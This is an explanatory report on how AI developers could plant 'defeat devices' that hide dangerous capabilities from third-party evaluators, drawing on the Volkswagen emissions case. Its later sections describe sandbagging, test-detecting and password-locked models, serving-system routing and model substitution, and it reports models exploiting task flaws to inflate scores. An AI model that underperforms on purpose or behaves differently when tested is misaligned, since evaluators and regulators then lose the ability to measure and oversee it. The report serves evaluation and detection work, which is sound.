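# Developer-inserted defeat devices and the integrity of third-party AI evaluations

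## Third-party AI evaluations and why a developer might want to mislead them

A third-party AI evaluation is a test of an AI model by an organization other than its developer, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a hired auditor. Developers cite the results to argue that a model is safe to release, and governments have begun to rely on them too. Before release, the evaluator can test only what the developer provides. A developer could exploit this by supplying a model that performs worse under test than in use, so that a dangerous ability goes unmeasured. Such a mechanism is called a defeat device, a term from emissions law, where the best-known case is Volkswagen's diesel cars.

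Most of the models in question are large language models, which take in and produce text and can now also operate other software through long chains of steps. A model's behavior depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, so the checkpoint a company sends to an evaluator may differ from the one it later sells. A prompt is the input to a model, made up of the user's question and often standing instructions from the company before it. Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) changes the weights, so it can change how the model responds to any later prompt.

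### What a low score means

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended computer network. Propensity evaluations measure what it tends to do, such as whether it lies to a user when a task goes badly. A model may be quite capable of writing malicious code and still refuse nearly every request for it.

A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has the skill to do so, but a model that fails may either lack the skill or have it without the evaluator finding a way to bring it out. Elicitation means bringing out a model's skills through better prompts, tools or further training, and it can change a score substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test in which Britain's AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments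 that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A score from a test like this is a lower bound on the model's ability, and nobody knows how far the true level is above it.

Unlike on most tests, a company wants a low score on a test for a dangerous capability, because a low score supports releasing the model sooner and with lighter safeguards. A low score is also easy to produce, since failing takes no skill, and the company can always offer the innocent explanation that the evaluator didn't try hard enough to elicit the capability.

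### Who runs the tests in late 2026

Developers run most AI evaluations of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside new models, and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some took money from the developers whose models they helped evaluate.

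Some third-party evaluators are government bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

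Among the nonprofits, METR is known for measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and Apollo Research for testing whether models deceive. Commercial firms also evaluate AI systems for clients. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) mentions the defence contractor Booz Allen and describes a race to become the recognised evaluators while companies wait for legislation. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the companies. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced models.

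Very little of this testing is compulsory. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) says that safety testing depends on companies voluntarily working with outsiders. Earlier agreements gave the US government access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that they did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the testing. California has gone further than most. Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the state's governor signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators. A panel of experts was then to advise on whether to require evaluators embedded in the companies.

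### From access to published result

An evaluation usually starts with an agreement between the developer and the evaluator about what the test is for. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm claims about critical capabilities and safeguards, and to supplement the companies' own expertise. Each type of claim requires a different set-up. OpenAI distinguishes between tests of what a model can do under strong elicitation, comparisons between models, and tests of whether safeguards hold against attack. It leaves propensity evaluations aside as a problem that needs more work.

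The developer then grants access, and how much it grants largely decides what the evaluator can learn. With black-box access the evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. Even this varies in quality. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include under it several extras that a developer may or may not provide:

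- checkpoints from different points in training;
- a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests;
- the raw reasoning text that the model produces before its answer;
- a way to switch off the safety filters that screen inputs and outputs.

A helpful-only version of the model and the ability to turn off its filters matter most for a capability test, because without them an evaluator can mistake a refusal or a blocked answer for a lack of capability.

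White-box access means that the evaluator can inspect the weights and the model's internal activity as it processes an input. Fine-tuning access means that the evaluator can train the model further. The evaluator can do this without seeing the weights, by sending training examples to the developer's servers and then querying the altered model. Charnock and colleagues use a slightly different scale, with a "grey-box" level in the middle. They place fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data at that level, and place fine-tuning at the white-box level only when the evaluator also chooses the loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise. Both count as fine-tuning access here, because both let an evaluator try to bring out a hidden ability through training. Charnock and colleagues judge that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do, and that black-box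 methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a secret trigger.

Developers have honest reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or help someone reconstruct parts of the model, and a helpful-only version, which lacks the usual refusals, is dangerous to share. Supervising outside access also takes staff time. Limited access alone is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, though it would suit a dishonest company just as well.

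The developer also controls how much time evaluators get. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to allow at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often get much less, citing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which outside testers had about a week. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find the obvious problems but lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. With a longer window, however, the model may change so much before release that the tested version no longer resembles the deployed one.

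Once the evaluator has access, it chooses tasks and builds a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. It then runs the tests and checks whether the scores measure what they appear to measure. These checks can change a result substantially. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

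OpenAI lists five such hazards: exploited shortcuts, refusals, test answers that leaked into the training data, broken tasks, and sandbagging, by which it means strategic underperformance by the model. The list does not include tampering by the developer. That omission is natural in a developer's guide, but it matters because evaluators rely on the developer throughout. OpenAI gives them guidance on how to get the most out of its models and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own software for coding agents. If the company is honest, this help raises scores and improves the test. But an evaluator that relies on it is also trusting the company to identify the conditions under which the model performs best.

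The results appear in the evaluator's own report, the developer's system card, or both. Evaluators also take the company's word for some things at this stage. In one case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The AI Security Institute warned in an early post that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe, and that such tests give a snapshot of its capabilities and vulnerabilities.

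### The price of crossing a threshold

Many developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous skill at which stricter rules apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. The company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

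This rule began to have practical effects in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them.

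Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave some idea of the disruption to the company's work. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI now had to monitor every use of Astra with tools, and it estimated that its monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Not all of these measures followed from the threshold, because OpenAI was also responding to a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which Astra had played no part. But the stricter treatment of Astra itself followed directly from the judgement that it might be Critical.

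OpenAI published that judgement itself, so the episode is not evidence of concealment. But it gives a rough idea of how much can depend on one test result. A less scrupulous company in the same position could save weeks of delay and a good deal of computing power if its model appeared to fall below the threshold. If outsiders were also going to test the model, the company would need their results to be low too, and not just keep its own quiet.

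Government thresholds create the same incentive. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified test of hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a model that meets the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to their first trusted partners. Companies are racing to release models, so a developer has some reason to avoid this delay, though the scheme is voluntary.

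### Reasons not to cheat

The simplest alternative to deceiving an evaluator is to refuse the test. In September 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the US government wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute did. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Nothing in this suggests that either company had a result to hide, but it does show that a developer can openly withhold a model from a leading evaluator. Developers would be more tempted to use defeat devices as tests become compulsory, or as customers and governments come to expect testing.

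Adverse findings also seem to have few consequences for companies at present. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, which the figure would miss. Still, a developer has less reason to falsify a bad result if it can let the result pass without public consequence. Bad results do have consequences at the thresholds, so the incentive to falsify them is strongest there.

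Developers also have a reason to show that their models are capable, because customers pay for capability. Curi notes that parts of current evaluation practice grew out of companies' efforts to advertise what new models can do. A developer that weakened its model for everyone would damage its own product, so a defeat device has to lower performance only during the test. Even then, the low score could look odd. OpenAI reported Astra's gains in coding and cybersecurity together, and a model that excelled at coding but failed at cybersecurity would invite questions.

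Staff could also expose the device. Someone has to build it, and others who run internal tests on the same model would see scores that do not match the published ones. AI companies have had whistleblowers before. Johnson mentions a former OpenAI whistleblower among the more than 200 people who signed a September 2026 letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. Legal penalties, where they exist, add to the developer's risk.

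### Whether it has happened

Short deadlines, limited access and refusals to submit a model all restrict what an evaluator can find, but none of them is a defeat device. Selective reporting is closer to one. Charnock and colleagues point to cases in which developers published only results obtained with safeguards on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypassed them. This can mislead the public about a model's abilities, but it does not change the model, and an evaluator who can turn the safeguards off will see the difference.

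Confirming a case would require evidence that a developer deliberately gave safety evaluators a model that hid a dangerous capability. None of these practices provides that evidence. They don't rule out such a case either, because if a defeat device worked, the evaluation report would show a low score that looked normal.

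## How emissions defeat devices worked and how they were caught

Before a car model goes on sale, it has to pass a laboratory emissions test. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. For decades the schedule and the other test conditions were public, so that any laboratory could repeat the measurement. Manufacturers could therefore write software that recognised the test.

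Most of the cases concern nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that damage the lungs. Diesel engines emit more of them than gasoline engines do, and the equipment that removes them reduces fuel economy, performance or durability. A manufacturer that ran this equipment only during the test could meet the limit and still sell a car with the qualities customers wanted.

### The legal definition

The US definition has several layers. EPA's *§ 86.1803-01*, part of the Environmental Protection Agency's rules for cars, starts with an "element of design", which can be hardware, software or a calibration, the settings that tune a component. An element of design counts as an "auxiliary emission control device" if it senses temperature, speed, gear or any other parameter in order to activate, adjust, delay or deactivate part of the emission controls. An auxiliary device is a defeat device if it makes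 those controls less effective under conditions that a driver could reasonably expect in normal use. There are four exceptions:

- the official test cycles already include a substantial share of those conditions;
- the vehicle needs the device for protection against damage or accident;
- the device does no more than starting the engine requires;
- the device works only in emergency vehicles, to stop them losing power during a response.

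Auxiliary devices are therefore legal in themselves, and every modern engine has many. Software can count as a defeat device even if it does not recognise a test and nobody designed it with testing in mind. For example, software that weakens emissions controls on cold mornings can qualify.

To get the EPA certificate they need to sell a model, manufacturers must also list every auxiliary device in their application, state what each one senses and justify any loss of emission control. Hiding a device is itself a violation. If EPA picks out a design for investigation, the manufacturer must show to EPA's satisfaction that the design does not reduce emission control unnecessarily in normal driving. The corresponding rule for heavy vehicles in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) lets EPA investigate using any driving cycle and conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use. A regulator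 can therefore build a case from measurements alone, without first finding the code.

The European Union uses nearly the same words in Article 3(10) of Regulation 715/2007, and Article 5(2) bans defeat devices with exceptions much like the American ones. The exception for protecting the engine caused years of litigation over "thermal windows", software that runs exhaust controls at full strength only within a certain range of outside temperatures. Carmakers argued that running the controls at full strength in the cold would clog engine parts. In December 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exception covers sudden and exceptional damage but not gradual fouling or wear. In July 2022 it considered a Volkswagen thermal window that gave full control only between 15 and 33°C. Much of Europe is colder than 15°C for most of the year, and the court held that the exception could not justify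 a defeat device that had to operate for most of the year in normal driving.

### From Cadillacs to the 1998 settlement

A switch for detecting tests can be very simple. *How They Did It*, a 2017 study of engine software by Contag, Li and colleagues, gives the example of Cadillacs that General Motors built between 1991 and 1995. When the driver turned on the air conditioning, the engine burned a richer mixture of fuel and air. This fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Laboratories tested the cars with the air conditioning off, so they did not detect the excess. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall about 470,000 cars, though the company called the dispute a matter of interpretation.

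In a larger case, the EPA announced a settlement in 1998 with seven makers of heavy-duty diesel truck engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo Trucks. Their software ran the pollution controls during the laboratory test of about 20 minutes and turned them off when a truck cruised on the highway, where NOx emissions were up to three times the limit. The companies paid $83.4 million in penalties and agreed to spend more than $1 billion on fixing the problem.

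That settlement also changed how regulators tested trucks. The manufacturers accepted emissions limits that applied across a wide range of highway driving, and they had to measure engines on the road. West Virginia University developed portable instruments for this purpose. Regulators still tested cars mainly in the laboratory. EPA engineers had built their own on-road system in the late 1990s, and early results showed a gap between laboratory and on-road emissions, but the agency closed the project in 2001.

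### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where the limit on nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile, far stricter than Europe's at the time. It chose a catalyst for its smaller models that traps them and needs extra fuel to clean itself. The company admitted in its criminal plea that managers had asked engineers for a defeat device because the cars could not pass the American test without one.

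The device ran on the engine control unit, the computer that reads a car's sensors and controls how much fuel is injected and when. Bosch, a German parts supplier, made the unit and wrote its software, and each carmaker then set the constants for its own models. The part that detected a test was called "acoustic condition", which suggested that it managed engine noise. Contag and colleagues reconstructed it from the code and Bosch's technical documents.

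When the engine started, the software checked the temperature of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure. In one version, the temperatures could be anywhere from −50 to 140°C and the pressure only had to exceed 795 hectopascals. These conditions excluded little except high mountains, so nearly every journey began in test mode. The software then ran other checks to determine whether to leave test mode. One was a timer that started when the driver first pressed the accelerator past a set point, and another counted the engine's revolutions.

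From about May 2007, the software used a more precise check, which tracked how far the car had travelled against the time since it first passed a set speed. Every car follows the same schedule on an official test, so this relationship is known in advance. The software stored a pair of curves for each possible test, marking the least and greatest distance a car could have covered at each moment. If the car's distance fell outside those limits, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out every test, it switched to road mode. Versions from 2007 had five pairs of curves, and those from 2009 had seven. Several pairs closely matched official American and European test cycles.

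The software assumed a test until it could rule one out, because mistaking a test for normal driving could expose the company, while the opposite mistake only made the car run clean for a while. According to the facts Volkswagen admitted in its plea, some American customers' cars developed hardware faults around 2012, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. The engineers added the angle of the steering wheel as a further check, since nobody needs to steer on a dynamometer. Contag and colleagues found this check in software released in December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating.

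In test mode the software loaded different engine settings. It could change the amount of fuel injected and increase exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds part of the exhaust back into the engine and lowers NOx. Recirculation also produces more soot, which fills the particulate filter. New York's attorney general alleged that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, although Volkswagen had to guarantee it for 120,000. In road mode less soot reached the filter, but the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

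### A road study that expected the cars to pass

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, commissioned the tests that uncovered the fraud. It wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean. It chose American models because US rules were stricter, expected them to pass, and paid researchers at West Virginia University about $70,000 to measure their emissions.

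In early 2013 the team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The Jetta used the NOx trap, while the other two injected urea into the exhaust to break down the gases. All three first passed the standard test at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. The researchers then fitted each car with portable instruments that sampled the exhaust and drove it through cities, over hills and along highways in California. They also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

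On the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit, except on a hilly rural route. The BMW result made it less plausible that the portable instruments were faulty or that no diesel car could meet the limit outside a laboratory.

Even so, the results did not prove cheating. Cars on the road face steeper hills, harder acceleration and colder air than cars on rollers, so some excess is normal. European scientists had been reporting a gap between road and laboratory emissions for years. In 2011 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that diesels built to the Euro 5 standard emitted 0.62 grams of NOx per kilometer on average, more than three times the limit of 0.18. Two years later it warned that car electronics could detect a laboratory test. The Commission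 and national governments could not agree on who should act.

### From the road study to the admission

The ICCT published the West Virginia results in May 2014 and took them to the EPA and the California regulator. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it began a recall of about 500,000 American cars for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem.

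California's regulator then tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the update had helped only a little. The regulator also ran a special cycle on the dynamometer to narrow down the cause. Volkswagen continued to offer technical explanations, but none accounted for the measurements. The two agencies finally made clear that they would not certify the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the discrepancy.

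Volkswagen gave in to that threat. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company admitted in September 2015 that three generations of cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests. The EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September. The notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, listed the steering wheel's position, vehicle speed, running time and air pressure as the inputs the software used to detect a test. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

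The affected American cars went back to the 2009 model year, so the device had gone undetected through about six years of official testing. Contag and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to find such software during a standard test by measuring only the exhaust. Revealing the gap took measurements outside the test, and the explanation came only under pressure from a regulator that could keep the cars off the market.

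### Searching the software itself

Contag and colleagues did their work after the admission, so they already knew what kind of device to look for. They wanted to find out how it worked and whether a program could detect it without anyone driving a car. They collected 926 firmware images, each a complete copy of the software on an engine control unit, and wrote a tool called CurveDiff to search them.

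CurveDiff searches for a code pattern that Volkswagen's test check required. At a given moment, Volkswagen's software looks up the shortest and longest plausible distances on two curves, then checks whether the real distance lies between them. CurveDiff finds such pairs of lookups in the code, extracts the curves and compares them with official test cycles. It flagged a potential defeat device in 406 of the images. In at least 268 of those, the test signal could affect exhaust gas recirculation, and the team confirmed for 247 that it changed the settings.

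These are counts of software versions, not cars, and a flag alone does not prove a device was active. But a match between stored curves and several official tests is hard to explain innocently. The search was at least a hundred times faster than testing each car on a dynamometer.

The tool would have missed the defeat device in the Fiat 500X, an SUV, which the researchers found by reading the documents and code by hand. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesels could not detect a laboratory test. In the 500X's software, the researchers found a timer rather than an acoustic condition or distance curves. For the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, the software could clean the NOx trap on a schedule labelled "homologation", meaning official approval. After that, about when standard emissions tests end, it could use only a separate "real driving" schedule,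 which cleaned the trap less often.

The researchers could do all this because copies of the software were easy to get. Patringenaru (2017), in *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, reports that some came from Volkswagen's maintenance website and others from forums for car enthusiasts. Kirill Levchenko, who led the team, said they found the evidence "right there in public view".

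### Penalties and court rulings

Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle civil claims in the United States. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in January 2017, and a judge imposed a $2.8 billion fine that April. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* put the company's total payments in fines and compensation at more than €32 billion as of July 2026, most of it in the United States.

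Some employees went to prison. American courts sentenced the engineer James Liang to 40 months and the manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years in 2017. A Munich court gave Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's Audi brand, a suspended sentence in 2023 after he confessed to fraud. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison. US prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time of the scandal, in 2018, but he has not stood trial there.

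In January 2026 the US Justice Department weakened enforcement by announcing that it would stop bringing criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems.

British courts have reached different results for different carmakers. Just Auto's *UK court rules Volkswagen cheated emissions tests* reports that the High Court found Volkswagen had put unlawful defeat devices in cars sold in Britain. A much larger later case, with about 1.6 million claimants and many manufacturers, depended on the meaning of Article 3(10), the definition of a defeat device that Britain had inherited from the EU.

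In July 2026 the judge, Sara Cockerill, read the definition of a defeat device narrowly. According to the High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense one or more features of the test, and its purpose must be to make the emissions controls work better when it senses them. There must also be an intention to make the controls behave differently under test. The claimants could not succeed just by showing that the controls worked less well on the road. On this reading, only three of the 20 sample vehicles contained unlawful devices: one Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën.

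In a later decision on damages in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, a second judge, Constable (2026), described both devices. The Mercedes software changed the engine's cooling when the temperature and air pressure matched those of the European test, and its timer ran slightly longer than the test. Cockerill inferred the software's purpose partly from this design and partly from the lack of a credible engineering explanation. The Peugeot-Citroën device split the main injection of fuel in two, mainly to reduce noise and soot. Its seven main conditions coincided with the most demanding part of the test, and in a road test it ran for only one second.

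The choice of definition decided much of the case. Cockerill recorded that most of the allegations would still have failed on a wider reading, but Constable notes that, by the claimants' calculation, 12 of the 20 vehicles would then have contained unlawful devices. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, says that the ruling puts Britain significantly at odds with much of Europe. In October, Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) reported that Cockerill had refused permission to appeal, which left the claimants to ask the Court of Appeal directly. Constable had meanwhile refused to delay the damages trial against Mercedes. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that the company has told the court it owes buyers nothing because they suffered no loss.

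A definition based on effects, like the American one, lets a regulator act on emissions data and puts pressure on the manufacturer to justify its design. The High Court's reading also requires proof of purpose, which is harder to obtain from outside the company, but it protects manufacturers from liability for ordinary engineering compromises. Legislators drafting a similar law for AI would face the same choice.

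### Testing on the road

Within days of the Volkswagen notice, the EPA wrote to all carmakers that it was adding tests designed to find defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported. It refused to tell them what the tests would be. Software can recognise a published speed schedule, but it is much harder for a manufacturer to prepare software for test conditions it does not know.

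The European Union made road testing part of the approval process. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways, with portable instruments attached. The EU first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on this drive, and later cut this to 1.43 times. Around the time it introduced road testing, it also replaced the old laboratory cycle and required manufacturers to disclose their auxiliary emission strategies. Another law, in force since 2020, lets the European Commission test cars already on the market and fine their makers.

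The gap narrowed for nitrogen oxides. Roadside sensors, which measure the exhaust of passing cars, have recorded much lower emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from those approved shortly before it. A gap remains for fuel consumption, which the road test does not limit. In 2024 the Commission reported that new petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory.

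Road tests can still be cheated, because they cover only certain ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style. A manufacturer could weaken the emissions controls just outside those ranges. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* argues that regulators therefore need both clear rules and rigorous enforcement tests outside the approval process.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI evaluations have the same weakness that Volkswagen exploited. The developer controls the product and often knows roughly what the test will look like, and the test can differ visibly from ordinary use. Evaluators can respond as the regulators did, by varying their tests or making them resemble ordinary use.

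Measuring the result is harder with AI than with cars. The West Virginia team needed three cars, portable instruments and a modest grant. Any Jetta produced the excess emissions in normal driving, and the team could compare them with a legal limit in grams per mile. Ordinary use of an AI model may never reveal whether it can break into a well-defended network, because few users try and safety filters may stop those who do. An evaluator has to elicit the capability, and if the attempt fails, there may be no second measurement to show that the low score was wrong.

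An AI model is also harder to inspect than a car's software. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch as code, and researchers could extract its curves and match them to a known test. A model's weights contain no such labelled instructions, even when an outsider can obtain them.

Volkswagen also lost physical control of its cars when it sold them. Anyone could buy one and test it without telling the company, and Volkswagen had to organise a recall to change the software in half a million of them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it at any time, or send an evaluator's requests to a different version from the one customers use, and the evaluator has no copy to test again later. Models with downloadable weights are closer to cars in this respect, since anyone can save a copy and test it even after the developer has replaced the model.

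## What counts as a defeat device in an AI system

Emissions law defines a defeat device by its effect on a car's emission controls, which an AI model does not have. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, derives a more general definition from three elements of the Volkswagen case: a way to tell a test from ordinary use, a hidden change in behaviour, and a test result that looks better because of that change. Each element is a condition on a model's inputs and outputs, so an outsider could in principle check it by experiment.

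### Ferrara's three conditions

The definition starts with a model, M, and two collections of inputs: those it receives in evaluation and those it receives in deployment, meaning ordinary use after release. The evaluation has a stated criterion, φ, which sets what counts as a good result. M contains a defeat device if some measurable property of the inputs, π, meets three conditions:

- π is more common in one collection than in the other: P_eval(π) ≠ P_deploy(π).
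- M's outputs differ systematically depending on whether π is present: M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0). The change must also be a hidden one, which means that neither the model nor the company running it has declared that π sets it off.
- The average result on the stated criterion is better in evaluation than in deployment, by at least some positive amount Δ: E_eval[φ(M)] − E_deploy[φ(M)] ≥ Δ > 0.

Software in Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests by the pattern of speed and distance on the rollers, then secretly switched the engine to other settings to produce the low emissions that the tests rewarded.

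The third condition can cover a model that hides an ability, even though such a model scores lower under test, because φ measures success at passing the evaluation, and a low score on a test for a dangerous capability is a pass. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of hacking tasks under test and 60% of the same tasks in use. If φ counts solved tasks, the gap is 5 − 60 = −55 percentage points, and the condition fails. If φ counts failed tasks, because failures are what support approval, the gap is 95 − 40 = +55 points, and the condition holds. Ferrara distinguishes this stated criterion, which a sandbagging model satisfies, from the intended one of measuring the ability accurately, which it defeats.

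The example uses the same tasks in both settings, but the formula does not require this. If evaluators set harder tasks than customers do, a model will fail more often in the test even without a defeat device. A fair comparison must keep the task the same and change only the setting, as Ferrara's proposed detection method does.

The definition is broad, and hidden dangerous capabilities are a small part of what it covers. Almost every test differs from ordinary use in some way, such as having longer prompts, and almost every model responds differently to longer prompts. Ferrara excludes safety filters that openly refuse requests, because their triggers are disclosed, and also excludes models that simply do worse on unfamiliar inputs. But the definition includes contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data and inflate the score. In Ferrara's survey of 30 documented cases,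 the change raises the model's performance in 12, lowers it in 12 and alters only the model's manner or stance in 6.

### What intent adds

Ferrara leaves intent out of the definition and records it separately, as the device's origin. Of the 30 cases, 19 emerged in training, and developers or researchers created the other 11. This definition suits test designers because a test that exposes an inserted device may well expose one that emerged in training.

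For a defeat device to count as developer-inserted, the company must also have added it on purpose to change a test result. This condition excludes most of Ferrara's cases. It also requires an investigator to prove purpose. A model's outputs can show that it weakens under test but not why, so evidence of purpose has to come from internal documents, staff, or a design with no other plausible use, such as the Mercedes timer that ran slightly longer than the European emissions test.

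Some cases would fall in between. Ferrara distinguishes strong emergence, in which a mechanism arises although nothing in the training conditions targeted it, from weak emergence, in which the developer's choice of training data or rewards helped to shape it. A company might make such a choice knowing how it would affect test scores. Or it might discover that a finished model underperforms in tests, though nobody designed it to, and not disclose this. The company would then have misled the evaluators just as badly without inserting anything.

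### Where the switch can sit

A switch in the weights comes from training, during which the model learns to behave differently in response to some feature of its input, such as the wording of a question or a sign that someone is monitoring it. Because the switch is part of the weights, an evaluator who obtains them can look for it.

A developer can also put the switch in the serving system, the software between the user and the model. This software can add instructions to a prompt, block a request, adjust the model's internal activity or route the request to another model. It also has information that the model may never see, such as which account sent the request and through which interface. The developer can turn the switch on or off at any time, and a copy of the weights would not contain it. But a switch in the serving system is harder to explain as an accident of training, because someone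 had to build it. In Ferrara's survey, no strongly emergent case relied on this kind of serving-system information.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 illustrates how much the serving system can affect a model's results. The two products run on the same weights. Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies to a small number of vetted partners, produced a working exploit for flaws in an older version of Firefox in 88.4% of attempts. Fable 5, the public version, screens requests about hacking and on most interfaces passes them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 8.8% of attempts on the same test. Anthropic considers Fable 5's hacking performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. Anthropic discloses this arrangement, but a developer could use a similar one to give two users of the same weights very different results without telling either of them.

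With substitution, the developer gives the evaluator a different model under the same name. No software has to recognise a test, because someone at the company already knows who the evaluator is. Each model taken alone behaves the same way for every user, so inspecting either set of weights would reveal nothing suspicious, and Ferrara's M has to stand for the whole service sold under that name.

### Test-triggered and key-unlocked devices

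A test-triggered device weakens the model when it detects a test and otherwise leaves the model at full strength. This suits a company that wants to sell the full model to everyone, but detection can fail in two ways. If the device misses a test, the evaluator sees the model's full ability, and if it mistakes a customer for an evaluator, the customer gets a worse product. Volkswagen's software favoured the second error by treating the car as under test until it could rule that out. Evaluators can try to cause the first error by making their tests look like ordinary work.

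A key-unlocked device leaves the model weak by default and restores full strength only for someone who holds a secret key, such as a phrase to include in the prompt. Researchers have built password-locked models that work this way. The device doesn't need to recognise tests, so evaluators can't defeat it by disguising them. Everyone without the key gets the weak model, so the device suits an ability that ordinary customers don't need but a few people do, such as hacking skills reserved for the company's staff or for one government client. If the company's servers supplied the key for paying customers, they would have to distinguish customers from evaluators and would sometimes confuse the two, as devices that try to recognise tests do.

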